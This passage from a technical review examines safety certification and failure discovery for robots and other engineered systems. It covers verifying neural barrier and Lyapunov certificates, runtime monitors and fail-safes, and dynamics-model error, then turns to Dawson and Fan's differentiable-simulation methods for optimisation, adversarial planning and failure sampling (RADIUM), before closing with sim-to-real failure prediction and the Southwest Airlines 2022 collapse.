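*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) presents a verification framework for systems with limited inputs. The framework checks a single smooth function that, like an rCLBF, certifies both safety and stability.

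None of these results covers a network as large as the one in the survey's six-dimensional spacecraft example, or a nine-state quadrotor. LOCUS would be even harder to check. On the TurtleBot, its barrier function took in 32 Lidar points, or 64 coordinates, and halving each coordinate just once would produce 2⁶⁴ boxes.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each robot in a group its own certificate instead of using one huge certificate for the whole group. Each robot's Lyapunov function may rise because of its neighbours, as long as the group settles overall. For example, if dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂, adding the two inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ decays at a rate of at least 1, even though either function may rise for a while. The method can also transfer certificates from a small group to a larger one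 with the same local structure. It helps with many similar robots, but not with a single robot that has many state variables.

### Using a certificate without verifying it

Dawson and colleagues argue that a certificate can be valuable even without exhaustive verification, because it gives the controller a useful training signal and allows monitoring at runtime. The trials in the previous section support the first reason. While the robot runs, a monitor compares how fast the certificate is changing with the required rate. If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies and the robot should switch to a fail-safe mode.

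The weak point is the switch, which may come when no safe action is left. Take x' = x + u again, with inputs limited to ±2 and the invalid barrier function h = x − 3. Above x = 2, even the strongest braking input leaves the state moving towards the limit, so the robot can no longer avoid crossing it. But the filter can still meet the barrier condition until x = 2.5, so the monitor raises no alarm before then. Even with full braking from that point, the state crosses the limit about 0.7 time units later.

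A fail-safe therefore needs its own guarantee, a set of states from which it is known to work, and the monitor has to trigger while the system is still in that set. In this example the set is x ≤ 2, and h = x − 2 is a valid barrier function for it. For a slow wheeled robot, braking may be enough and the set may be easy to find. A drone can't simply stop its motors, so finding the set can be as hard as the original problem.

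The monitor also checks only the rate of change. If the learned function wrongly labels an unsafe state as safe, the robot can enter that state without triggering an alarm.

Engineers can repair a certificate by adding the states where alarms were recorded to the training data, much as they would with a solver's counterexamples. This can address failures that the solver's model would not predict. But the robot has to run into each violation first, and after retraining there is again no proof that the conditions hold elsewhere.

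### Errors in the dynamics model

Verification can find an error in the certificate, but not in the dynamics model used to check it. Suppose an engineer has verified h = x − 2 for x' = x + u, with u between −2 and 2, but the real system is x' = 1.5x + u. At x = 1.9, which is safe according to the certificate, x still rises at a rate of 0.85 under the strongest braking input, u = −2, and soon passes 2.

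A monitor can sometimes catch this. If it measures the real rate of change and the preferred input is zero, it raises an alarm when x passes 0.8. The real system can still be held there, since braking works up to about x = 1.33. However, an error in the estimated state can hide a violation or cause a false alarm.

The alternative is for the proof to allow for model error. If the real dynamics differ from the model by at most d, and the slope of h is at most G, then dh/dt can differ by at most Gd, so a certificate that meets its condition with a margin of Gd remains valid. Li and colleagues describe a similar check for discrete-time systems with bounded disturbances, treating the disturbance as extra variables. Zhou and colleagues also allow for model error in their verification condition.

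Finding the bound is the hard part. Dawson and colleagues suggest estimating the error from data when an engineer does not know its form or size. They describe work in which a neural network learned how the real dynamics changed the certificate conditions, and a simulated two-legged walker with 14 state variables adapted to changes in the mass and inertia of its limbs. But a learned correction can be wrong in conditions that the data does not cover, and a verifier that uses the correction will not detect this.

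## Searching for failures and repairing them

Verifying a certificate requires a model simple enough to analyse, and engineers rarely have one for a car that steers by camera or for a regional power grid. In his thesis, Dawson argues that existing verification methods either need mathematical models that are hard to build, or treat the system as a black box and need a great many simulation runs. They also give little guidance on fixing a design once a failure turns up.

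His alternative is differentiable simulation, in which the simulator also computes how its outcome changes with each parameter. Software can do this automatically by applying the chain rule to every step of the program. An engineer can then follow these gradients in one direction to improve the design and in the opposite direction to find conditions that break it.

### Optimising a whole design

Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, split a simulator's inputs into two groups. The engineer chooses the design parameters θ, such as controller gains. Nobody controls the exogenous parameters φ, such as sensor noise or friction. A cost function J scores each simulated run, and a higher cost is worse. The optimiser looks for the θ that minimises

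mean of J + λ × variance of J

over 512 random draws of φ. The variance term penalises designs that do very well in some conditions and badly in others.

Their first example is a robot that must pass through a narrow gap, locating itself by its measured distance from two beacons. The optimiser chose the beacon positions and two controller gains, six numbers in all. It took 3 minutes 34 seconds on a laptop, and the result performed 8.4 times better than the initial design. The initial design was a poor one, because its beacon placement made the robot drift, and the optimised design was not compared with an experienced engineer's best attempt. On a real TurtleBot, the robot stopped about 10 centimetres from its target using the initial design and within 5 centimetres using the optimised one. The lab emulated the beacons, calculating their readings from the robot's odometry and laser scans.

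In the second example, two TurtleBots push a box to a chosen position and angle. This design has 454 parameters, most of them weights of a neural network that plans the robots' paths. Optimisation took about 45 minutes and improved performance by 44%. The team then ran the optimised design on real robots without further tuning, but reported no success rate.

Automatic differentiation saves more time as the number of parameters grows. The usual alternative, finite differences, changes one parameter at a time and reruns the simulation after each change. Automatic differentiation took 32% less time than finite differences with six parameters and was about 19 times faster with 454.

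### What the statistical certificate bounds

Dawson and Fan also "certify" their designs, but their certificate is an estimate of the worst case from random simulations. It is not a function of the state and provides no guarantee that covers every state.

For the beacon design, they simulated 1,000 random draws of φ and kept the largest error in the robot's estimate of its own position. They repeated this 1,000 times. By a theorem from extreme value statistics, if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution that is not a single point, that distribution belongs to a family with three parameters: a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. The engineer fits these parameters to the 1,000 maxima. If ξ is negative, the fitted distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, which is an estimated upper bound on the error. If ξ is zero or positive, the distribution has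 no upper end, and the engineer can only use a high percentile.

The 97% confidence level for ξ was 0.059, which is positive, so Dawson and Fan could not conclude that the error has any strict bound. They report a 97% level of 0.21 metres instead. Each maximum covers 1,000 runs, so a 97% chance that the maximum stays below 0.21 metres means that about one run in 33,000 exceeds it. The largest error will tend to grow over more runs.

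For box-pushing, the certificate limits sensitivity to friction. At the 97% level, the result changes by at most 0.63 metres per unit change in the friction coefficients, though this is again not a strict bound.

These figures assume that the draws are independent, that the blocks of 1,000 are large enough for the theorem to apply, that φ follows the distribution the robot will meet, and that the simulator is accurate. Dawson and Fan compared the fitted distributions with simulated data and found them neither too optimistic at the 97% level nor too cautious at the 3% level. This comparison supports the statistics but cannot test the simulator's accuracy. They also note that random sampling needs many runs to capture rare events.

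### Planning against an adversary

In *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, Dawson and Fan (2022) plan by searching directly for damaging disturbances instead of waiting for them to turn up. They write the robot's task in signal temporal logic, a language that combines inequalities with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one example, a satellite must eventually come within 0.1 metres of a target, but must remain at least 2 metres away until its speed drops below 0.1 metres per second and stays there.

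The logic also gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. Suppose the satellite slows to 0.08 metres per second while still 2.5 metres away, holds that speed, and gets as close as 0.04 metres. It beats the distance requirement by 0.06 and the speed requirement by 0.02. Both must hold, so the run's margin is the smaller number, 0.02. Dawson and Fan replace the minimum and maximum operations with smooth approximations so the margin has a useful slope.

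The method then alternates between a planner and an adversary:

1. Start a list with eight random disturbances.
2. Adjust the plan by gradient descent until it does well on average over the list.
3. Hold the plan fixed, and adjust the disturbance by gradient ascent until the plan does as badly as possible.
4. Add this counterexample to the list and return to step 2. Stop after ten rounds, or when step 3 gives the same disturbance twice in a row.

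Because the list keeps old counterexamples, a plan cannot improve its score simply by fitting the latest one.

In the experiments, the disturbance was the satellite's starting position and velocity. The comparison method optimised the plan over 64 random starting states. Over 50 trials, it produced 14 plans that failed under adversarial disturbances, while the counterexample method produced 3 and took 54 seconds rather than 114. A second mission also required the satellite to spend ten seconds between 2 and 3 metres from the target. The counterexample method failed in 4 trials of this mission and the comparison method in 17. The counterexample method usually added only two counterexamples to its eight random starts, so a few well-chosen disturbances helped more than dozens of random ones.

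Mixed-integer programming can guarantee that it will find a plan if one exists, but it could not solve a single instance to optimality within an hour. Dawson and Fan give up that guarantee for speed. Their adversary uses gradient ascent, which can stop at a local peak and miss a worse disturbance elsewhere, so it is weaker than a solver that proves no counterexample exists. In the one hardware run they report, a TurtleBot on a simplified mission met the requirement with a margin of 0.0255.

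### Why sample failures instead of finding the worst one

An adversary that looks for the worst case returns one disturbance at a time. MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* reports that the Texas blackout of February 2021 made Dawson wonder whether engineers could have found the grid's weak points beforehand. Dawson said that considering only the most severe or likely failure misses much of a system's behaviour, and that "we wanted to prioritize identifying a diversity of failures".

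Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, therefore draw failures at random, with probabilities that favour disturbances that are both plausible and damaging. If p₀(φ) is the prior probability of a disturbance, meaning how likely it is before anyone considers its effect, they sample from

p(φ | θ) ∝ p₀(φ) exp(J(θ, φ)).

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, add a threshold J*, the cost at which a run counts as a failure:

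p(φ | θ) ∝ p₀(φ) exp(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊).

The simplest reading of [z]₊ is max(0, z), which RADIUM's theoretical analysis uses. Take a threshold of 10 and three possible disturbances:

| Disturbance | Prior probability | Cost | Share of samples with the threshold | Share with the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate failure | 0.04 | 11 | 71% | 7% |
| Severe failure | 0.01 | 15 | 18% | 93% |
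| Harmless | 0.95 | 5 | 11% | 0.4% |

A worst-case search would return only the severe failure, although the moderate one is four times as likely. Without the threshold, the severe failure would also dominate, because a case's weight grows exponentially with its cost. The threshold makes both failures appear in proportion to their prior probabilities and removes most of the harmless case's weight.

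The algorithm uses a smooth version of [z]₊, the exponential linear unit, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 otherwise. It gives severe failures a little extra weight, at most a factor of e, about 2.7. With this function, the shares in the example become about 69%, 25% and 6%.

Real problems have far too many possible disturbances to list. The wind field in one of the drone tests has over a thousand parameters. The method therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, whose chains move through the space of disturbances in small steps. In the gradient-based version, each step moves towards greater weight, with some random noise added. The algorithm accepts or rejects the step by a rule that makes the chain visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its weight. The noise helps a chain leave one kind of failure and find another, and several chains run in parallel. RADIUM also phases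 in the failure term gradually, so that the chains spread out before they concentrate on failures.

Dawson and Fan prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the number of steps a search needs grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. But their bound also includes a factor of e^(40LR²), where L limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change and R is the radius of the region where the prior may be irregular. Even if LR² is only 1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem helps explain why gradients are useful in large problems, but the bound is too large to be a practical guide to how long a search should run.

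### Repairing the design

Repair uses the same idea with the roles exchanged. Given a set of sampled failures φ₁, …, φₙ, RADIUM samples new controllers from

p(θ | φ₁, …, φₙ) ∝ p₀(θ; θ₀) exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊),

where the prior p₀ favours controllers close to the original, θ₀. In the example above, the original controller exceeds the threshold by 1 and by 5 on the two failures, or by 3 on average. A repair that lowers their costs to 9 and 11 exceeds it by 0.5 on average. With the simple max(0, z), the exponential term for the repair is e^2.5, or about 12, times as large. The repair therefore wins unless it lies so far from the original that the prior outweighs this.

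A repaired controller can fail in new ways, so the algorithm samples a fresh set of failures after each round of repairs. An outdated or narrow set can make a bad design look safe. In the 2023 experiments, Dawson and Fan tested each design against 100,000 random disturbances. On the drone formation and power grid problems, repairs made using two other methods, random sampling and adversarial gradient descent, appeared to fix every predicted failure, but the tests still contained many high-cost cases. Only Dawson and Fan's sampling methods accurately predicted how badly the design could perform. Designs optimised on random disturbances sometimes had a lower average cost, probably because those cases were easier.

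In a power grid example from MIT News, conventional searches identified a single line as the most vulnerable, while the sampling method found that losing a second line as well could cause a complete blackout.

RADIUM extends the method to controllers that use camera images, which requires a differentiable renderer as well as a differentiable simulator. Gradients are less reliable with images, because a small movement can suddenly hide one object behind another. In tests on these controllers, adversarial gradient descent did no better than a search without gradients. RADIUM still achieved low failure rates, which the paper attributes to the accept-or-reject rule, since it can discard the large steps that bad gradients produce.

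### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, however long it runs. The sampler may have missed a region, or the prior may give too little weight to a disturbance that is common in practice. The simulator may also leave out the cause of a failure, such as the loose cables and dropped data packets that Dawson and colleagues give as examples. Dawson told MIT News that "the flavor of failures is going to shift" from mechanical faults towards failures in how automated decisions interact with the physical world. If so, simulation may be able to reproduce more failures, but only if it models that interaction well.

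The hardware tests give some reason for confidence. In one, a robot arm had to push a bottle aside without knocking it over. The crude simulator treated the bottle as a cylinder on a flat surface, but the real arm still failed as predicted and succeeded with the repaired controller. Dawson told MIT News that "in reality, this system fails when we predict it will," but the paper shows only one failure and one success. According to the paper, the simulator would also miss some failures, such as the bottle catching on an uneven table, and predict others that would not happen.

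RADIUM's test with a one-tenth-scale car provides actual failure rates. The car used a depth camera in a simulated highway task and on real hardware:

| Controller | Failure rate in 1,000 simulated trials | Failure rate in 20 hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The repair helped in both simulation and hardware, but in hardware the original controller failed only five times in 20 trials and the repaired one failed once in 20. If the six failures were distributed at random across the 40 trials, the original controller would have at least five of them about 9% of the time. The repaired controller's true failure rate could also be as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. In simulation, the repaired controller avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre, so some of the added safety may come from attempting less.

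The simulator also greatly underestimated how often the original controller would fail. If the true failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures would occur in only about one of every 700 sets of 20 trials. The simulator correctly identified the safer controller, but its failure rate did not predict the rate on the real car.

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from REALM, found a larger gap. It tested a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block and a small racing car that followed a set line. A predictor based only on simulation found real failures with 11% accuracy for the arm and 36% for the car. The arm's simulator modelled the block and the tip of the arm, but not the arm's own dynamics.

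Their remedy is to run a small number of hardware trials where the simulator predicts no failure. They fit a statistical model of risk to the simulated and real results, then choose further trials from the regions the model still labels safe. Each trial either supports that label or reveals a failure the simulator missed. Accuracy rose to 89% for the arm and 100% for the car.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between REALM and NVIDIA, develops this further. The method estimates how closely an easier-to-run simulator tracks the target system near each candidate scenario, and corrects the simulator's prediction accordingly. It then picks scenarios where the target system is likely to fail and that are unlike those already tested. With the same number of target tests, it found up to twice as many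 failures as the best competing method. The tests included a real four-legged robot, but in two of the four tasks the target was itself a simulation.

### Working back from a real failure

After an accident, engineers know that the system failed but not why. The last part of Dawson's thesis deals with this kind of diagnosis. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) apply it to the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022, when the airline cancelled more than 16,000 flights.

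Dawson and his colleagues built a model of the airline's network and used public arrival and departure times to infer unrecorded details, such as ground delays and the number of aircraft at each airport in the morning. They had only a few days of failure data, which a neural network can easily overfit. Their method, CalNF, trains one network on normal days and on several random resamples of the failure days, then adjusts a small label to find the version that best fits all the failure data.

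The results suggest how bad weather in a few cities became a national problem. Ground delays rose at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at Las Vegas. Yet over the following days Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas ran increasingly short of aircraft. Nearly half the planes bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix went through Denver or Midway first, so delays there could leave Las Vegas and Phoenix without planes.

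Dawson and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism. Southwest's aircraft positions are not public, so they could not check the inferred shortages directly. The method also does not estimate how likely such a failure is to recur.
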